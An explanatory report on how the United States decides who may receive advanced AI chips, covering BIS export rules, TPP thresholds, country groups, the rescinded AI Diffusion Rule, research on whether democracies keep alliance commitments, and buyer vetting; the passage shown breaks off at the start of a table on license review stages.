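# How governments decide who may receive AI technology: export controls, shared values and end-use promises

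## What is controlled, and what does end use mean?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without government permission. This permission is called a license and often carries conditions. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers most AI-related controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS said the aim of its 2022 and 2023 rules was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

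Export controls are hard to apply to chips because a chip that models proteins for a hospital can be physically identical to one that helps plan missile strikes. Inspecting the chip therefore reveals little about whether it should be exported. The decision depends on the end use (what the item is finally for) and the end user (who finally uses it). Both are still in the future when the exporter applies for a license, and both can change after delivery. Diversion is the movement of an item to a user, place or purpose other than the one authorized.

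### The journey of one server

Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign parent orders a server built around the H100, a data-center chip from the American designer Nvidia. Nvidia sends the design files to a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Sending these files from the United States is already an export, even though no hardware has moved, because the EAR also cover technology and software. The foundry makes the chip, a packaging firm joins it to its memory, and a manufacturer builds it into a server, possibly in another country.

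A shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a reexport. A seller shipping a finished server from Taiwan to Malaysia may need an American license even if the server never enters the United States. Since November 2026, BIS has required a license for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and several other countries, citing diversion risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

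Once exported, a server can need a license again even if it never moves. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. This covers a sale to a neighboring company as well as the owner's decision to use the same machine for a different purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the case that now most directly worries data-center operators, in which chips already installed abroad can require new authorization if the operator starts renting enough of their capacity to Chinese-owned customers.

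Most trade does not require an export license. BIS's *Part 734* distinguishes whether an item is "subject to the EAR" from whether a particular transaction needs a license. Many goods fall under the regulations but can ship without a license.

### What is on the lists

BIS's Commerce Control List gives each kind of item a classification number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover products of equivalent performance in other categories, so a powerful server is still controlled if its maker classifies it as, say, an encryption product. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to these chips (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

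The list also covers the machines that make chips, including lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and tools for etching and depositing thin layers. Controls on these machines are meant to make it harder for a country to produce its own replacements for the chips it cannot buy.

Surveillance tools are scattered across several entries. One covers code-breaking equipment and digital forensics products, which investigators use to extract data from devices. The State Department licenses most weapons and other defense articles under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, while BIS controls some less sensitive military items.

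AI models no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS created one in January 2025 for certain model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model, and rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The EAR generally does not cover published software in any case. Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the list are classed as EAR99, and most of them need no license unless the buyer or the purpose raises a problem.

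### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a way to tell an AI chip from an ordinary processor, and it uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to entry 3A090 define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. TPP is the total for all the processing units on the chip.

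Manufacturers' data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so their published figure already contains the factor of 2. For the H100, Nvidia publishes about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Using the 8-bit figure gives the same result, because the chip runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long and the two changes cancel. The calculation uses the chip's "dense" speed, not the "sparse" speed that Nvidia also advertises, which is roughly double because it assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

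Under the October 2023 thresholds, a chip falls into the stricter class, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800 (Mondaq, 2023). The H100's TPP of 15,800 is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. This second test stops designers from avoiding the limit with small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers some weaker chips, and there is a carve-out for chips below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers.

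TPP can also be used to measure whole facilities. The November 2026 rule on rented computing sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s by the arithmetic above. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

TPP measures only a chip's maximum arithmetic performance. Performance in practice also depends on memory speed, software and the links between chips, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in how useful they are for training a model.

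### The three triggers

BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists five kinds of facts that determine an exporter's duties: the item's classification, its destination, the end user, the end use, and conduct such as financing a weapons project. For most sales, whether a license is needed depends on the item, the destination, and the end user or end use.

Whether an export needs a license usually depends on both the item and its destination. The item's entry on the control list gives a reason for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the exporter checks whether that reason requires a license for the destination country. Some entries name groups of countries directly. Country Group A:5 contains the countries eligible for the most favorable license exceptions, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China.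 An H100 has the same classification whether it goes to a German-owned company in Germany or a company in China, but only the export to China needs a license because of its destination.

Now suppose that the buyer in Germany is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The sale needs a license even though the destination is the same, because the requirement depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. This requirement applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces it to November 2023.

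The end-use trigger can apply to ordinary goods. Part 744 of the EAR, where BIS sets out prohibited uses and users, begins with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. An office computer in the residual EAR99 class can need a license if the exporter knows it is going to a missile program. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule simply by not asking. The license exceptions that ease trade with favored countries generally do not lift these prohibitions.

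"End use" therefore has two meanings in the AI rules. Sometimes it refers to purpose, as with weapons, but often it refers to who benefits. For example, a Chinese-owned company in Germany needs a license for its H100s even if it only wants to forecast rainfall. A reviewing official may consider that purpose, but the company still has to apply.

### How American law covers foreign goods

There are three main ways American licensing rules can apply to foreign-made goods, such as the server in Malaysia, which came from a Taiwanese factory.

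The simplest is origin. American-made items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, however many times they change hands.

Foreign goods fall under the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of their value. Suppose a foreign machine worth $100,000 contains $20,000 of controlled American parts. The usual ceiling is 25 percent, so a sale to Malaysia would normally fall outside the EAR. A sale to Iran or North Korea would fall under it, because the ceiling there is 10 percent. For some goods, including certain lithography equipment for making advanced chips, the ceiling is zero. The zero ceiling for that equipment does not apply if the country that first exports it also controls it.

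The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to an item with no American parts. It potentially covers a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a plant where a "major component" is itself such a product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential machine can be enough.

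The rule has several versions, each with an added condition about where the item is going or who is involved. One applies to Russia and Belarus, for example, and others to particular companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled items without a license. The version for advanced computing chips covers destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept this scope when it rescinded the rest of the surrounding rule in November 2026. An item that meets the conditions is subject to the EAR, and the exporter then works through the three triggers as usual.

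Leading chip factories depend on some American equipment or software, so in practice the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly every advanced AI chip, and they can cover Chinese ones too. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR and told companies to confirm with the supplier that the necessary authorizations were in place.

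### Four things that "trust" can mean

A license application depends on someone's promise about how the technology will be used, and officials have to decide whether to trust that promise. Their decision involves at least four different judgments.

Shared values concern what a recipient thinks the technology should be used for. A government that would refuse to track peaceful dissidents with face recognition shares a value with an exporter that objects to the practice. Shared interests concern what the recipient stands to gain or lose. A monarchy with no elections may guard American chips closely because it wants the next shipment, or because it fears the same rival. Present intentions are narrower, covering only what a particular buyer plans to do with a particular server. The ability to keep a promise depends on things like locks, customer records, competent staff, and enough independence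 for the operator to resist pressure from a parent company or a government.

Evidence for one of these judgments is often poor evidence for another. The Malaysian operator may be sincere and still rent its server to a shell company whose owner it never identified. A friendly democracy may have weak customs enforcement, and a buyer with excellent security may be lying. A long alliance is weak evidence that a new data center checks its customers.

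The license triggers do not match the four neatly. A country list could rest on any of them, and it is impossible to tell which from the list alone. The headquarters test largely ignores present intentions. It looks more like a proxy for interests and ability, since it picks out companies that a rival government might be able to command. End-use statements bear on intentions, but only as the buyer reports them. When BIS created a preapproval route for foreign data centers in 2024, it spoke of "trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites". Trust based on a list of requirements is probably the easiest kind to administer, but meeting the requirements may or may not predict what a buyer will do.

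### Timeline of the US rules

- October 7, 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduces controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking for China.
- October 17, 2023: BIS releases BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with new chip thresholds, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- November 17, 2023: The license requirement for companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau begins, wherever they operate.
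- October 2024: BIS publishes its preapproval route for foreign data centers.
- December 2, 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widens the controls on chipmaking equipment and foreign-made goods.
- January 13, 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and a control on model weights.
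- January 16, 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds duties for foundries and packaging firms.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 30, 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more.
- November 10, 2025: BIS suspends that ownership rule until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).
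- January 15, 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.
- May 31, 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the headquarters test still applies worldwide.
- July 2026: BIS amends its chip rules for the second time that year.
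- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule that BIS (2026) announced four days earlier takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

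## Do exporters judge a country's values or its usefulness?

American officials judge a foreign buyer partly by its country, which they sort into the EAR's lettered groups before they know who the buyer is. No group is defined by form of government, although values appear in the history of at least one.

### How the country groups work

Four of Group A's six columns follow membership of the multilateral control regimes, informal bodies whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and apply them through their own laws. A:1 corresponds to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods; A:2 to the Missile Technology Control Regime; A:3 to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items; and A:4 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. BIS does not copy the membership lists exactly. For example, China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but BIS leaves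 it out of A:4, according to the footnotes in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

BIS decides for itself which countries go into A:5 and A:6. For A:5 countries, the Strategic Trade Authorization exception removes the need for individual licenses on many military, space and dual-use items if the parties meet its conditions. A:6 countries get a narrower version. Most A:5 countries belong to all four regimes, but BIS does not require this. India entered A:5 in 2018 while still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) entered in July 2026 without belonging to any of the four.

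Group B is a long list of countries that qualify for milder exceptions, such as one for shipments of limited value. Group D lists countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missiles (D:4), as well as countries under arms embargoes (D:5). Group E covers countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism or places under a broad embargo of its own.

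A country can be in Country Groups B and D at once, as the UAE was until July 2026. Exporters could send it certain national-security items without a license because it was in B, but they could not use some other license exceptions because it was also in D:3 and D:4. For instance, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone at a trade fair in the UAE if the drone was subject to missile-technology controls. That exception is now available, though the drone still needs some form of authorization.

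BIS applies the groups more bluntly to advanced chips. In July 2026 it enforced a license requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring the earlier requirements for those D groups. Israel is in D:4 because of missiles but is exempt because it is also in A:6, while Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and has no such exemption.

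China is in D:5 because of an American arms embargo that dates from the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. BIS now bases its chip controls on the D:5 list and justifies them mainly on military grounds, although China's listing came from a human-rights judgment.

The UAE's promotion is the best recent evidence of what earns a country better export treatment. BIS cited the UAE's cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export-control system, which a BIS officer stationed in the country helps to monitor. Most of these reasons concern shared interests, and the last concerns the ability to keep a promise. BIS did not mention elections, courts or the press. The new privileges cover only government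 agencies and companies that BIS has approved, not the whole country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS made its most explicit attempt to rank countries for access to AI computing. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement more for some countries than for others. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempted allies and about 120 countries under caps.

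The 18 favored countries were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located in one of them could use an exception to buy chips without a license if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in a favored country. A Polish-owned data center in Germany would not have qualified. Buyers using the exception also had to sign a certification that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the favored group or rent such companies enough capacity to train the most advanced models.

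At the other end, BIS kept its existing strict rules for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, and would normally refuse a license.

All other countries fell into the middle group. From 2025 to 2027, each could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, under ordinary licenses. BIS would presume approval up to that cap and refuse applications beyond it. The cap could double if the country's government gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. In late January 2025, the official list in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) had a heading for countries that had given these assurances, but listed none.

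Two routes eased the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. A data-center company that wanted far more could apply to become a "National Validated End User", which required passing a security review and accepting continuing conditions. An approved company's allocation in each country would rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. These chips did not count toward the country's cap. By 2027 one approved company could therefore have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as all the ordinary license holders there combined.

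BIS set the company allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It did this partly to keep American developers ahead. In the explanatory text preceding the regulation, BIS described technological leadership as a core national security interest. Fear of diversion doesn't fully explain the limit, because a company had to meet BIS's security requirements before it received any allocation. Even a reliable buyer in a friendly middle-group country would have faced a ceiling.

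Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for a broader status, "Universal Validated End User", which let them build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization. Mondaq (2025) summarizes the main limits on where they could put their computing power. At least 75 percent had to stay in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent could go to any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

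Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and the 18 allies combined. The remaining 250,000 could go to the middle group, but no single country there could receive more than 70,000, so the company would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. The limits applied no matter how secure the data centers were. They seem designed to prevent any single country outside the allies from becoming a major center of AI computing.

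BIS gave two criteria for the favored group. A government had to have measures to prevent diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI for "common national security and foreign policy interests". When BIS applied the same list to model weights, it replaced the common interests with "significant economic benefits". Neither version mentions democracy or human rights.

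Values come up elsewhere in the preamble. BIS warned of mass surveillance and quoted a presidential memorandum on the danger that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide". All 18 favored allies were democracies, so democratic government may have been necessary for a place on the list, but it was not sufficient. BIS put Portugal, Estonia and Poland in the middle group, although all three are democracies and NATO members. It is hard to see from the published criteria why Spain passed and Portugal did not.

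Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments. When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. BIS kept an exception that lets chips move through foreign factories and warehouses during production. There is no record of how the caps would have affected diversion, or of which governments would have offered assurances to raise them.

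### Eleven countries compared

The table below compares present access with two rough measures, one of values and one of alliance. The ratings come from *Freedom in the World* (2025) by Freedom House, an American organization that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties. The last column describes the destination rule for an ordinary, locally owned buyer after November 19, 2026.

| Country | Freedom House rating, 2025 | US defense treaty | License needed for advanced chips? |
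|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Free | Yes, bilateral | No |
| Poland | Free | Yes, NATO | No |
| Israel | Free | No | No |
| Brazil | Free | Yes, Rio Treaty | Yes |
| India | Partly Free | No | No |
| Singapore | Partly Free | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | Partly Free | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Partly Free | No | Yes |
| Thailand | Not Free | Yes, Manila Pact | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | No | Yes |
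| UAE | Not Free | No | Yes, except for the government and approved companies |

Freer countries face fewer license requirements here. Three of the four countries rated Free need no license, compared with one of the four rated Partly Free. All three countries rated Not Free face a license requirement, though the UAE has a large exemption. Defense treaties are less closely tied to access, since only two of the four treaty partners have open access. Those treaties also differ widely in practice. NATO has a permanent military command, while the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual-defense pact for the Americas, has little organization to carry it out.

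An Emirati ministry can receive advanced chips without a license but a Brazilian ministry cannot, even though Brazil is an electoral democracy, has a defense treaty with the United States and belongs to two export control regimes. BIS restricted Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries because it judged their risk of diversion unacceptable, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have put every country in the table except Japan in the capped middle group.

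Ownership can also outweigh location. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt from the new requirement in those five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. An American-owned data center in Kuala Lumpur can therefore avoid a requirement that applies to a Malaysian-owned one in the same city, although both depend on the same customs service. Buyers in Israel need no license because of their location, but Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that makes it easier to have advanced chips manufactured.

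A comparison of eleven hand-picked countries cannot establish why BIS favors some over others. Rich democracies tend to have alliances, capable customs services and close business ties with the United States, so the possible causes are hard to separate. A proper test would cover every country and follow each one over time, to see whether access changed after a change in government, a new treaty or a smuggling case. It would also need data on license decisions, because a country that must apply for licenses may still receive most of what it asks for. Freedom House measures how a state treats its own people, which is at best indirect evidence of whether it will keep a promise to a foreign supplier.

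### Do democracies keep their promises?

The usual argument that democracies are more likely to keep their promises is based on domestic politics. A democratic leader who breaks a public promise has to answer to an opposition, a press and voters. Courts and legislatures make it harder to reverse a commitment quietly, and a new leader inherits the same laws and much of the same civil service. The argument assumes that elected politicians face greater consequences for breaking their word, not that they are more honest than other people.

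Political scientists have tested this idea on military alliances, where the promise is in writing and a war shows whether a state keeps it. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found that states had honored their obligations in about three-quarters of cases. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds examined wars between 1816 and 1944 and found that non-democracies broke their commitments more often than democracies, and major powers more often than minor ones. Violations were also more likely when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed the treaty.

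Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argued that the leaders and coalitions that sign an alliance may be out of power when war comes, and that voters who liked the alliance in peacetime may be unwilling to honor it. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on an ally's side.

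The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Leeds read the terms of each treaty and counted a violation only when a war had triggered a specific obligation. Gartzke and Gleditsch focused more on whether allies joined the fighting. A state that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has kept its promise, but its partner may still feel abandoned. Leeds's narrower measure is probably the better comparison for export controls, because an exporter cares whether the recipient does what it specifically agreed to do.

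Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested the turnover argument more directly in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They identified cases between 1919 and 1989 in which a new leader came to power with support from different social groups than the predecessor's. These changes made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance early, but they found no such effect in democracies. This is a strong reply to the turnover argument about abandoning treaties, but it does not settle whether democracies fight alongside their allies.

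Democracies also seem to choose their promises carefully. In *Careful Commitments* (2015), Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds found that democracies were more likely to make agreements with limited obligations, such as a duty to consult an ally in a crisis. This may partly explain their good record of keeping promises.

States have honored their wartime alliance commitments less often than the early figures suggested. In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the record to 2003 and found that states had honored their commitments only about half the time over the whole period, and in less than a quarter of cases after 1945. Leeds's 2003 study covers only the years up to 1944, so its finding about democracies is based on a period with far fewer democracies and very different alliances.

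On balance, the studies suggest that democracies are modestly better at keeping their commitments, most clearly when the obligation is specific and a new government has to decide whether to respect it. This evidence is useful for judging assurances between governments, such as those that could have doubled a country's cap under the Diffusion Rule, but much less useful for judging the companies that buy most chips. A broken alliance is almost always public, while a reseller who ships servers to an undisclosed customer hopes that nobody will notice. Voters cannot punish a breach they never hear about, and even if they hear about it, they may not blame their government for a private company's fraud.

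### The case for judging interests and diversion

An exporter worried about chips reaching China could therefore skip the question of values and ask whether a country controls its own reexports, whether its customs officers inspect shipments, and whether investigators can find out who owns a trading company. These factors bear more closely on the risk of diversion than the country's values do, and they can improve without a change of regime. Asking a monarchy for customs records also causes less diplomatic trouble than asking it to hold elections.

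Shared interests can reinforce those controls. A government that depends on American weapons has more to lose by cheating than one that only wants more chips.

Diversion risk alone does not explain the American record, however. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that smuggling networks could try to exploit the UAE's well-connected logistics hub, and it promoted the UAE anyway. Four months later it restricted Singapore, another logistics hub, over diversion. One difference is that the UAE had negotiated a technology agreement with Washington in May 2025, and BIS limited access there to approved recipients. Investment and military cooperation may have mattered as much. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered, and an official who wants to reward a partner can describe the decision as a judgment about risk.

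A diversion test also misses harm that a recipient does within the terms of the license. An interior ministry can keep every chip in the authorized building, allow every inspection and use the chips to identify people who attend protests. If the license did not forbid that purpose, the chips have not gone to the wrong user or the wrong use. The exporter has to decide whether it objects to what the recipient openly wants to do, and shared values matter directly to that decision. American officials apply human-rights criteria to some exports, especially surveillance equipment, but a country's place in the chip rules depends little on them.

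A diversion test is better at predicting where the chips will go, but a country's values matter more for predicting how a recipient that does not divert them will use them. That use is a serious concern if the recipient is a security service and a smaller one if it is a commercial data center with private customers.

### Governments change and the chips stay

An exporter's judgment about a country can go out of date after delivery. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighter jets under the Shah, a close partner of the United States. After the 1979 revolution, the new government kept the jets and flew them for decades. The sale had rested on shared interests that turned out to depend heavily on the Shah.

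A country can also move away from shared values, and BIS is slow to change its country group when that happens. Freedom House lowered India from Free to Partly Free in 2021, three years after BIS had moved it into A:5. Turkey has been rated Not Free since 2018 and is also in A:5. BIS would find it awkward to remove a large ally or partner after each bad election or crackdown, and removal would not bring back anything already delivered.

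The exporter's government changes as well. BIS said the Diffusion Rule's company allocations would give industry a predictable three-year roadmap, but a new administration abandoned the rule within four months. A foreign government that had passed new export-control laws to earn a higher cap would have done so for nothing. This resembles the problem Gartzke and Gleditsch described, with the United States as the unreliable democracy.

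Chips lose their value faster than fighter jets, which is an advantage for the exporter. A recipient that wants to train competitive AI models needs new hardware every few years, so threatening to withhold the next generation gives the exporter some leverage. The threat is weaker against a government that needs only enough computing power to run existing models, including those used for surveillance. It is also weaker if another country can supply good substitutes.

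An exporter can limit its risk by delivering in stages, so that a hostile successor government inherits a smaller stock. The Diffusion Rule's rising allocations and annual reviews would have allowed this, and its licenses would generally have been valid for one year. But the one-year limit applied to shipping the chips, so the expiry of a license would not have led to the return of chips already delivered.

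## How is a buyer vetted, and what can vetting reveal?

After judging a country, officials must also judge the company that placed the order. Most of what they know about it comes from the company itself or from an exporter who wants to make the sale. One example is the Malaysian company described earlier, whose order for an H100 server must now go through the full American licensing procedure.

### The buyer's statement

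The supplier applies for the license and tells BIS what it is selling, who will handle the goods on the way, who will use them and for what. BIS sometimes also requires a "support document", in which the buyer or the buyer's government confirms these details. Under the rules in eCFR's *Support documents for evaluation of foreign parties in license applications*, BIS routinely requires one for many exports to China and for some weapons, and can demand one with any other application.

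A private buyer in Malaysia would normally sign a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The ultimate consignee is the final recipient, and the purchaser is the company that pays. In the statement, the buyer describes its business and says whether it will use the goods itself, build them into something else or resell them. BIS does not accept a preprinted letterhead as evidence of who signed the statement or where the goods will go, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations.

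When a buyer is in mainland China, the importer usually has to get a signed and sealed end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. BIS requires one for any computer that needs a license, whatever its price, and for most other listed goods when the order exceeds $50,000. The chip controls are aimed at China's armed forces, and the ministry is part of the same government, so its seal is weak evidence that those forces will not use the computer. But the seal does make a breach more embarrassing, because the government has put its name to the promise.

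An exporter must tell BIS everything it knows about the destination, end use and end user, even if this contradicts the buyer's signed statement. Under BIS's *Part 750*, if BIS later finds that the application contained a false statement, the license is void from the day it was issued, so shipments already made under it count as unlicensed.

### Lists of names

The supplier also checks every party to the sale against the Consolidated Screening List, a government database that combines several departments' lists. Two of its BIS lists mean quite different things.

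BIS puts a company on the Entity List when officials have specific reasons to believe that it has acted, or is likely to act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides, by majority vote to add a company and by unanimous vote to remove one. According to CustomsMobile, the committee must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless all its members agree to wait, and a member that loses the vote can appeal through higher committees up to the President.

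The Unverified List contains companies that BIS could not confirm as genuine, often because officials could not complete a check. A company can be listed because its own government refused to let inspectors in. Exporters can still sell to listed companies, but they cannot use license exceptions and must get a signed statement before making a shipment that needs no license.

Both lists are searched by name, and they miss a great deal. *Harnessed Lightning* (Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, 2021) identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment in Chinese military purchasing records. Only 8 percent of them appeared in American export control and sanctions lists. A clean result shows only that the company isn't listed under that name, which is true of nearly all honest companies and most dishonest ones.

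### Who owns the buyer

For advanced chips, the headquarters test means the supplier must also identify the buyer's ultimate parent. For other goods, ownership has traditionally mattered less. A listed company's subsidiary could keep buying if it was a separate legal entity and not on a list itself.

BIS tried to end this with its affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties hold at least 50 percent. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the listed parties' shares are added together, so a buyer is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

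The 50 percent rule also applies through a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a trading firm. The rule covers the holding company, so its whole 50 percent stake counts, and the trading firm is covered too, even though the listed company's economic share in it is only a quarter. Control without enough ownership does not automatically bring a buyer under the rule. If a listed company owned 49 percent of a buyer and appointed its entire board, the rule would not cover the buyer.

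BIS suspended the affiliates rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China paused restrictions on rare-earth minerals. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, and the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the new date matches the end of the extended truce. BIS justified the rule as a way to close a loophole, and whether that loophole stays open now seems to depend on trade negotiations.

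The suspension does not change the headquarters test for chips. If a Chinese company on the Entity List owns 60 percent of a Malaysian engineering firm, an exporter needs a license to send that firm H100s. The exporter can generally sell the firm ordinary laboratory equipment without a license, but would probably need one to sell the same equipment to the parent.

Exporters often cannot find out exactly how much each shareholder owns. Under a BIS warning known as Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows of a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake must find out, or get a license, before it ships. Crowell & Moring advises that this duty survives the suspension, but that is open to doubt because the suspension also covers the part of the EAR that contains the red flags. A cautious exporter would investigate anyway, since a listed shareholder is an obvious reason to ask who will really use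 the goods.

### What an exporter is supposed to know

Legally, an exporter's "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, though BIS has not set a percentage. BIS's *Part 772* lets officials infer this awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

In practice, exporters apply the standard by looking for red flags, the warning signs that BIS publishes. One is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A buyer also raises a red flag by being vague about the end use, offering cash for an expensive item, or turning down routine installation and training. In May 2025 BIS added red flags for the diversion of advanced chips, as Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related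 To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. An exporter who sees a red flag can still make the sale, but only after finding an innocent explanation.

The standard can cover sales that checking a list would miss. In July 2025, the American chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to China. According to the Justice Department, its Chinese subsidiary had sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias for a military university on the Entity List. Some employees in China knew about the connection and hid it from the company's compliance staff. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) notes that BIS based its settlement not just on what the company actually knew but also on what it had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly likely.

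For data centers, BIS now presumes that an exporter knows its chips are going to a restricted use if the customer cannot or will not provide enough information about how it vets its own customers, according to Holland & Knight.

### Four departments and ninety days

BIS has nine days after registering the Malaysian application to return it, decide it or send it to other departments. The Defense Department looks mainly at risks to national security and regional stability, and the Energy Department at nuclear risks. The State Department reviews the widest range of issues, including terrorism and the crime-control category that covers some police equipment. The regulation still lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a reviewer, although that agency became part of the State Department in 1999.

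If the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 days |
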